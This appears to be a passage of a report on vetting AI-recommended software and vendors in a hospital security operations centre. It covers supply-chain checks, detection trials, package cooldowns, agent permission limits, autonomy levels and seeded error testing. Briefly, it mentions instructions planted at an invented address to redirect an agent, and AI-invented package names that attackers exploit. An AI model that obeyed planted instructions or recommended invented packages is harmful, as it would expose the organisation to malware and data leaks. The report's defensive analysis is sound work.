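Dependencies are the other packages a piece of software needs, and installing one small utility may bring in dozens of them. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists these components, so the analyst can look up each version in OSV. The analyst should also look for scripts that run during installation, since they can do harm before anyone opens the program. The analyst can do this safely by downloading the package's archive and listing its contents without installing or running anything. Churilov inspected one newly registered package this way and found only a description file,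 with no code, scripts or dependencies.

The last step is to run the software on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer) that holds no passwords or patient data and has no network access. The analyst can watch which files the software opens and which addresses it tries to contact.

This is also the place to test whether the tool works. Suppose the analyst prepares 1,000 log lines, 25 of them in unusual formats, and the utility returns only 975 because it dropped the unusual ones without warning. None of the earlier steps would have revealed this.

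### What NIST and CISA ask buyers to check

Buying a product means depending on the company behind it, often for years. NIST's main guide to this risk is *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161; Boyens, Smith et al., 2022). The current version, Revision 1, includes updates to 1 November 2024 that clarify its advice on vulnerability reports and software bills of materials (SBOMs) and correct errors. In December 2025, NIST added a fillable questionnaire that helps buyers decide what a supplier assessment should cover.

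NIST's control *SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews* covers a supplier's security processes, any foreign ownership or influence, and its ability to assess its own suppliers. The buyer or an independent third party can do the review, and may use public information and intelligence as well as the supplier's documents.

CISA's *Software Acquisition Guide* is a questionnaire on governance, the software supply chain, secure development, secure deployment and vulnerability management. CISA published it in 2024 and released a web version in August 2025, which MeriTalk describes as free to use. The supplier fills in the answers, so they are claims for the buyer to verify.

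The *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024), by CISA and the FBI, notes that many compliance standards cover how a company protects its own offices and systems (enterprise security). Relatively few cover how well the software it sells resists attack (product security). A vendor can therefore hold a security certificate and still ship a product with a default password.

CISA also lists evidence that buyers can collect without asking the vendor:

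- whether the basic version includes security logs and single sign-on, which lets staff use one central login
- whether the vendor has a public policy for people who want to report vulnerabilities
- whether it files prompt and accurate CVE records for flaws in its products
- whether it has signed CISA's Secure by Design Pledge and published its progress.

A long list of CVE records can count in a vendor's favour if it shows that the vendor finds and discloses flaws. A vendor with no records may have excellent software, or may not be disclosing the flaws it knows about.

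In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a requirement that federal agencies obtain statements from software producers that they followed secure development practices. It called the process "unproven and burdensome", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains that agencies may still use the form for these statements and can decide whether to request software bills of materials (SBOMs). Other buyers can ask for both, but the statement is not an independent check because the vendor is vouching for itself.

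### Taking one vendor through the checks

Suppose the hospital asks an assistant for software to watch its laptops and servers, and the assistant recommends a product from Tarnbeck, an invented vendor. The assistant adds that the product detects 99 per cent of attacks, that half of the largest banks use it and that an independent laboratory ranked it first.

The hospital first takes the company name and registration number from the draft contract and looks them up in the government's company register. Tarnbeck exists, has traded for seven years and is registered at the address in the contract. The register also lists a foreign parent company, which the assistant did not mention. Someone now has to assess who could gain access to the hospital's data, though the foreign parent isn't a reason to reject Tarnbeck. This check would have exposed a made-up company, but it cannot expose a bad product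 or a registered company that exists only on paper.

The hospital next checks Tarnbeck's security certification. Tarnbeck's website displays a badge for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The body that issued the certificate confirms that it is genuine and in date, but it covers only Tarnbeck's head office, not the cloud service that would store the hospital's data.

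Tarnbeck also supplies a SOC 2 report, which is an audit of a service company's controls ("SOC" here does not mean security operations centre). These reports are usually confidential, so the auditor may not send one to a prospective customer, but the hospital can find the auditor's contact details itself and ask whether the report is authentic. It then checks which systems and dates the report covers and which exceptions the auditor noted. An exception about slow removal of former employees' accounts would matter more to the hospital than the report's general conclusion.

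The hospital checks Tarnbeck against CISA's list and finds that it has a disclosure policy and files CVE records, but security logs come only with the more expensive edition. CISA wants them in the basic version, with at least six months of logs from cloud services at no extra charge, so the hospital asks for both in the contract.

Tarnbeck offers three customers as references. These are probably its happiest customers, so the hospital looks for others through public contract notices and a network of hospital security staff. It finds two hospitals that use the product and one that stopped. The former customer says the product slowed older machines and produced too many alerts at night. None of the three hospitals can say how many attacks the product missed, since a customer rarely learns about an undetected attack. The hospital has not confirmed the claim about banks, so it gives that claim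 no weight.

The hospital checks the ranking on the laboratory's own website and finds that Tarnbeck did come first of five products in a test against malware on Windows laptops. Tarnbeck had paid for the test, which used an older version of the product. The laboratory did not include Linux servers or attackers who log in with stolen passwords, and it did not report false alarms. The result is some evidence that the product recognises malware, but not that it would protect the hospital's servers.

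Before the trial, the hospital runs the software checks on Tarnbeck's installer. The download comes from the address in the contract, the signature belongs to the registered company, and the hash matches. The SBOM lists an old component with a known flaw, which Tarnbeck fixes when the hospital asks. The hospital then runs the installer on an isolated machine for two days, and it contacts only the addresses in Tarnbeck's documentation.

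### A trial with 40 known attacks

So far, the hospital knows that Tarnbeck is real and that its software is probably safe to install, but not how well the product detects attacks on a hospital. To find out, the security team installs it on a sample of ordinary machines for two weeks and replays 40 known attacks on test machines with the same configuration. The team doesn't tell Tarnbeck which attacks it has chosen or when they will run. It also decides in advance that, to pass, the product should detect at least 80 per cent of attacks of this kind.

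The product detects 34 of the 40, or 85 per cent. With so few attacks, chance could easily have moved the result by several points. The Wilson interval, which Churilov used for his package figures, gives a range for the true detection rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.85), *n* is the number of attacks (40) and *z* is 1.96, the usual value for a 95 per cent interval. The formula becomes (0.898 ± 0.121) ÷ 1.096, which gives a range of 71 to 93 per cent. The product could be missing from about 7 to 29 per cent of attacks.

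The trial is large enough for the hospital to reject the advertised figure. If the product detected 99 per cent of attacks like these, it would have about a three-in-a-million chance of missing six or more out of 40. Tarnbeck may have measured its 99 per cent on easier attacks, but the hospital can stop expecting that rate on its own network.

The trial does not show whether the product meets the 80 per cent mark, because the range extends well below it. Tarnbeck would have needed to detect 37 of the 40 attacks for the whole range to lie above 80 per cent. Testing more attacks would narrow the range. If the product had detected 170 of 200, also 85 per cent, the range would be 79 to 89 per cent.

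A breakdown by type of attack is more useful to the hospital than the average. Suppose 24 of the attacks used malware and 16 used stolen passwords, and the product detected all of the former but only ten of the latter. Its detection rate for attacks with stolen passwords would be 63 per cent, with a range of 39 to 82. If the hospital worries most about stolen passwords, that rate matters more than the 85 per cent average.

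The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the 40 attacks are independent and resemble the ones the hospital will face. If the team had replayed eight attacks with five small variations of each, the product might catch or miss all five variations of an attack together, and the true uncertainty would be greater. Attacks the vendor has already studied are also easier to detect than new ones.

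The team also has to count false alarms, since a product that flagged everything would detect all 40 attacks. If Tarnbeck's product raised 30 false alarms a day on the ordinary machines and each took ten minutes to check, they would take up five hours of an analyst's day. A larger rollout would produce more.

If the hospital already has a detection product, it should test that product against the same attacks. Suppose the old product detects 30, including three that Tarnbeck missed, and misses seven that Tarnbeck detected. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven across those ten attacks would still happen about a third of the time. The trial therefore gives the hospital little reason to pay for a replacement. A second round with more stolen-password attacks would help the hospital decide, and it could run the same test on a rival product.

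### Which checks have measured effects

Few of these checks have been measured for effectiveness. The best figures come from *Names Can Hurt*, which tested whether registry details could expose invented packages. A rule that flagged any package with no listed maintainers or no link to GitHub had an average F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. A trained classifier that used ten features scored about the same, at 0.98.

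That result supports reading the registry page, but it probably overstates how well the rule would work against an attacker. Each model's test set contained only 2 to 12 invented packages. PyPI's public data usually leaves out the number of maintainers, so the rule could flag small genuine projects. An attacker could also add a GitHub link in seconds, which Raj and Sahu did not test.

If the listed hash is genuine, a matching hash is strong mathematical evidence that the downloaded file is the one listed, though busy staff may compare hashes incorrectly. Isolation also helps because malware can't steal a password from a machine that has none.

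The vendor checks rest mostly on expert judgement. CISA explains why each group of questions in its *Secure by Demand Guide* matters but gives no figures on whether buyers who ask them suffer fewer breaches. The judgement is reasonable, since a buyer who contacts a certificate's issuer will catch a forgery that the badge alone would not reveal. It is less clear how often doing this changes a purchase. In a trial, the hospital can measure the product directly, which gives it evidence about its own case even without a general study of whether trials lead to better purchases.

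### A shorter version for a live incident

An analyst dealing with an intruder cannot spend two days watching an installer, so the shortened version keeps the checks that catch fakes quickly and relies on isolation to limit damage from anything they miss.

1. Look for a tool that the organisation has already checked, even if it is slower or less convenient.
2. If there is none, find the publisher's page without using a link from the AI, and copy the exact name from there.
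3. Read the registry page. Stop if the publisher is unknown, the first release is recent or the source code is missing.
4. Compare the signature or hash with the publisher's.
5. Run the tool on a copy of the logs, on an isolated machine with no network access. Keep it away from the machine that holds the original evidence.
6. Count the lines that go in and come out, and search the output for an event that is known to be in the logs.
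7. Write down the tool's name, version and source, and finish the full checks after the incident.

Step 3 would have stopped the hospital from installing the three-week-old package from an unknown publisher, and step 6 would probably have caught the genuine utility that skipped lines. The short version doesn't cover the dependencies, so the tool should stay on the isolated machine until someone has inspected them.

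A hospital that may need outside help during an incident should sign a contract with a response company beforehand, because an incident is a bad time to choose a vendor. If it has to hire one in the middle of an attack, it can still look up the company in the official register, call it on a number that did not come from the AI, and speak to one customer the hospital found on its own. A short contract and limited access to the hospital's systems would then reduce the harm from a poor choice.

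## Which workflow controls work when a person misses the error?

The checks on software and vendors help only if someone carries them out, and an analyst at the end of a night shift may skip them. Workflow controls limit the damage when nobody spots the mistake. Most come from ordinary security practice, and few researchers have measured how well they work against bad AI advice.

### Approved-software lists and internal registries

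With an approved-software list, a computer runs only programs that the organisation has cleared. It usually identifies them by the publisher's signature or the file's hash. In the hospital example, the workstation that held the evidence would have blocked an unknown log utility, however convincing the assistant's answer was.

If such a list approves Python, then Python may run any package an analyst downloads, because the computer checks only the approved program. To prevent this, the organisation can keep an internal registry of checked packages and set every installer to use only that registry. An invented package name then produces an error message, even if an attacker has registered it on PyPI. The firewall also has to block the public registries, or an installer may use them when the internal registry has no match.

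Nobody seems to have counted how many bad AI recommendations either control stops in a working SOC. The case for them is based on how they work, since an installer can't fetch a package from a store that doesn't hold it. The installer can still fetch a package that reviewers approved by mistake.

Both controls need staff to review requests and keep the approved versions current. Under pressure, an analyst may run the tool on a personal laptop, paste the package's code into a script, or get an exemption that nobody later removes. A fast review route for incidents, along with exemptions that expire automatically, makes these shortcuts less tempting.

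### Waiting periods for new packages

A waiting period, or cooldown, stops an installer from using a package version until it has been public for a set number of days. This gives security companies and other users time to find malicious code. Willison (2026) lists the main Python and JavaScript installers that now offer a cooldown. In July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, began waiting three days by default.

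Past attacks give some idea of the benefit. Nesbitt's *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks William Woodruff examined had a window of opportunity of less than a week. According to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million weekly downloads, were discovered about three hours after release. Datadog, which sells tools that find compromised packages, also found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one package within a day of its release.

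These attacks happened while many people were installing new versions immediately. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) argues that this record may not continue once waiting becomes standard. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait depend on others being compromised first, and proposes that registries hold every release in a queue before distributing it. Woodruff answers that security companies can inspect a release while everyone else waits. But Datadog and ActiveState (*beyond dependency cooldowns*) expect patient attackers to delay their malware until the waiting period ends.

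The evidence also applies poorly to package names that AI invents. Woodruff was mainly concerned with attacks on widely used packages, where many people might notice a problem. A package under an invented name may have only a few users, so its malware could go unnoticed for months. The package in the hospital example first appeared three weeks earlier, so it would pass a seven-day wait. The hospital could require a longer wait, such as 90 days from the first release, for any package it has never used, but this is untested.

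*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects turned on Dependabot's waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026, most often setting it to seven days. None dropped it entirely, which suggests that they found the wait tolerable. The study did not measure whether waiting prevented any attacks. One other project misspelled the setting, so its file appeared to impose a four-day wait but imposed none.

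A waiting period delays security fixes as well as malware, so Willison advises people to watch for security advisories about the packages they use. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* describes a rollout that needed exceptions for internal packages and for a registry that did not publish upload times. The engineer also shortened the wait for one recently installed package instead of exempting it permanently. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, which promotes an alternative approach, warns that a blanket delay becomes "another brake pedal developers learn to route around".

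### Automatic package checks

A program can also check every package an AI suggests before an installer runs. The system in *Names Can Hurt* makes the model try again when it suggests a suspicious package. Of 300 requests, 186 produced clean code at the first attempt. Retries raised the total to 214, and a larger model raised it to 228, or 76 per cent. The other 72 would have ended in a warning not to install. These figures rely on the system's own detector to identify clean code, so some may be too high or too low.

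The check caused little trouble on routine work. The smaller model used up its retries on one of 20 security and operations requests, compared with 22 of 30 in the group most likely to provoke invented names. But staff would soon switch off a check like the system's early version, which gave up on 79 per cent of a smaller set of requests, largely because it mistook ordinary words and abbreviations for package names.

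Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, tested a checker for invented packages on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. On ordinary programming requests, the models invented almost no packages once the researchers accounted for packages that are imported under one name and installed under another. On requests for obscure or invented libraries, the checker raised ten flags, based on registry details, that a simple existence check missed.

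All ten flags came from two packages, and the researchers did not establish that either was malicious. Their statistical test treats the flags as ten separate pieces of evidence, which makes the advantage look more certain than it is. The checker gave each package about a 30 per cent chance of being a problem, so a team could send such cases to a person instead of blocking them. All three researchers work at NewCo Partners, a Paris firm, and tested their own checker.

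*Slopsquatting*, Park's 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, found that coding agents invented about half as many package names as models working without an agent's tools. Cursor invented even fewer when it could look up documentation and search the web, but it didn't eliminate the problem. In one case it gave Python users the name of a JavaScript package, so a lookup has to use the registry for the project's language.

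Park tested the agents on only ten tasks, chosen because models had invented the most names on them. Some improvement was likely on a second attempt anyway, since bad luck contributes to the worst results. Several tasks also included requests for specific libraries that did not exist. Trend Micro sells security products, but its finding that no method removed the problem does little to promote any of the agents.

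### Limits on what an AI agent can do

An agent can do only what its account and environment allow. A SOC can give it an account that can read logs but cannot install software, disable users or change firewall rules. If the agent has to run code, it can use a sandbox, an isolated environment that resets after each run. Park recommends logging every command and letting the sandbox contact only approved addresses.

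Park did not test these limits. They would reduce the harm from an agent's bad choices, though they would not improve its choices. For example, an agent with a restricted account could not have changed anything outside the sandbox, even if it had followed the instructions that Spira and colleagues planted at an invented address. Read access can still be dangerous, because an agent with access to both patient records and the open internet could leak the records.

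Requiring approval for an agent's actions slows work, and analysts who tire of the requests may give the agent permanent permission to run any command or let it use their own administrator accounts. A SOC can reduce this temptation by allowing harmless actions without approval, so that requests are rare enough to get attention.

### A second person to approve

Separation of duties means the person who asked the AI cannot approve the resulting purchase or change. The purchasing or change-management system enforces this by rejecting approvals from the requester's account.

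Suppose the requester and the approver would each miss a wrong recommendation 46 per cent of the time, the miss rate for wrongly cleared attacks in the phishing trial. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it about 21 per cent of the time (0.46 × 0.46). If the approver reads only the requester's AI summary, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to 46 per cent. The approver should therefore start with the registry page, laboratory report or trial results. This also helps against a planted memory, which affects the requester's assistant but not the original documents.

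These percentages illustrate the arithmetic and do not come from a test of two-person approval in security purchasing. Two-person approval needs a second qualified person, and a small SOC may not have one at night. Busy colleagues may approve each other's requests without reading them, and a buyer may split a purchase to stay below the approval limit. During an emergency, the hospital could let one person act but make the new tool's access expire the next day unless a second person renews it.

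### Setting autonomy by harm and reversibility

A SOC could not function if two people had to approve every database lookup. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of AI autonomy. At Level 0, people do everything. At Level 1 the AI advises, at Level 2 it prepares an action and waits for approval, at Level 3 it acts under supervision, and at Level 4 it acts with only periodic audits.

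They calculate autonomy (*A*) from the task's complexity (*C*), its risk (*R*) and people's trust in the AI (*T*), all on a scale from 0 to 1:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

The two λ values weight complexity and risk. If both are 0.5, a task with complexity 0.6 and the maximum risk of 1 gives 0.8 for the first bracket. Autonomy is then 0.6 (Level 2) when trust is 0.5, but 0.92 (Level 4) when trust is 0.9. A team that has come to trust the AI would therefore let it take its most dangerous actions without approval.

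The framework's formula for trust includes the AI's explanations, past performance and certainty. Explanations are a doubtful reason to grant more autonomy, because in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, they made people accept more wrong answers. The formula also leaves out whether anyone can undo the action.

A safer rule would use the five levels but set a ceiling for each action, based on how much harm it could do and how easily it can be reversed. No amount of trust could raise that ceiling. Similarly, in one of the framework's Level 2 examples, the software waits for an analyst's confirmation before isolating critical servers. The table applies the rule to four actions at the hospital. The ceilings are judgements that nobody has tested.

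| Action | Harm if the AI is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching an alert, such as adding who owns an address | A misleading note affects the next decision | Yes, if the original record stays intact | Level 4, with read-only access |
| Closing an alert | An attack continues unseen | Only if someone realises the alert was real | Level 3 for low-risk alerts with sampled reviews; Level 2 for critical systems |
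| Isolating a server | A clinical service stops | The connection can return, but missed care cannot | Level 2; Level 3 for ordinary laptops |
| Installing a new tool | An attacker's code runs | Not reliably, because stolen passwords stay stolen | Level 1 until the tool passes its checks |

Reopening a closed alert takes one click, but nobody has a reason to look at it again. Wrongly isolating a server causes complaints within minutes, so staff will probably discover that mistake sooner.

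Waiting for approval can also do harm. If ransomware is spreading from a server at 3 a.m., the SOC needs a named person who can answer immediately. It could also agree in advance on a smaller step the AI may take alone, such as blocking the server's connections to the internet while leaving its connections inside the hospital open.

Mohsin and colleagues support the framework with a simulation in which an LLM assistant called CyberAlly helped defenders during staged attacks on a simulated port. They report that response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes and the share of false alarms from 70 to 35 per cent. They do not describe a comparison group that faced the same attacks without the assistant, or report how often analysts approved a wrong action. Analysts did have to reverse some unintended blocks, which they could do because a block is easy to lift.

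### Experience from a company's SOC

Procedures in real SOCs are less tidy than in a simulation. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues from a 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, describes six months in a company's SOC, where two graduate students worked as analysts and built LLM tools with the staff. One tool looked for the root cause of an incident, another wrote database queries, and a third found machines whose security software had stopped reporting.

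The third tool drafted an email to the machine's owner, and a person had to review it before the tool sent it, which matches Level 2. Analysts also asked for guardrails on the root-cause tool's output. The query tool needed written examples of how analysts worked, but the analysts had little time to write them until the SOC's director required it.

A month after the students left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. This shows that staff found the tools helpful, but it is weak evidence of their accuracy because Hahn and colleagues do not report how often the tools were wrong or whether analysts noticed the errors.

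One analyst said better queries reduced the need to contact users about suspicious activity. This saves time, but asking an employee about a strange login is an independent check. A faulty query that returns nothing can look like a clean record, so a SOC should keep contacting users about the most serious alerts.

### Measuring misses with planted errors

In seeded testing, someone inserts recommendations known to be wrong, such as an all-clear for a recorded attack, and counts how many get past reviewers. A SOC can use this to measure how often its reviewers catch errors.

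If the hospital plants 50 errors and analysts accept 23 of them, the miss rate is 46 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 50) = 0.138

The margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 60 per cent. With 200 planted errors, the margin would be about 7 points.

Fifty errors are enough to show that reviewers miss many, but too few to detect a moderate improvement. If the hospital changed its procedure and analysts then missed 15 of the next 50 (30 per cent), the difference could be due to chance. The uncertainty is greater if the hospital has only five analysts and one of them accepts almost everything.

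The result can also give a rough count of the real errors that nobody found. If analysts catch 54 per cent of the planted errors and 27 real ones over the same period, the real total may be about 27 ÷ 0.54 = 50, which leaves 23 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, so if they are harder to catch, more than 23 remain.

A useful test plants errors rarely, because people are worse at spotting rare problems. A test with an error in every tenth recommendation could make reviewers look better than they are. The system also has to stop a planted recommendation before it takes effect, or the test could disconnect a working server.

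Analysts should know that tests happen, but not when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, colleagues will warn one another about planted errors. The hospital can also test its technical controls by trying to install a harmless package that they should block. That test would have exposed the misspelled setting that Tanaka and colleagues found.

### What standards and the law require

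NIST's incident-response guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), recommends that organisations triage and validate incident reports and record what responders do during an investigation. NIST's preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI. Both documents are voluntary for most organisations, so neither requires a human to check AI advice unless a contract or another rule adopts the document.

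Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias (the article's term for the tendency to over-rely on the output), interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

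Most SOC tools probably fall outside Article 14 because they are not high-risk under the Act. Safety components of critical digital infrastructure are high-risk, but under recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. A security tool could still be high-risk because of another use, such as monitoring and evaluating staff behaviour.

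The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in employment and critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

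Critics of mandatory oversight object that it can exist in name only. An employer can appoint an overseer who has thousands of alerts to review and no real power to disagree, then blame that person when the AI is wrong. Knowing the risk may not help much, since the analysts in the phishing trial knew the agent's error rates and still deferred to it.

Defenders of the duty can reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, which an organisation can test by planting errors for reviewers to catch. If reviewers miss half of them, that is good evidence that the organisation's human review is a weak safeguard. It can then reduce the reviewers' workload, lower the AI's autonomy or restrict its permissions. An overseer with real authority to stop the system can also respond to failures nobody foresaw when setting those permissions.
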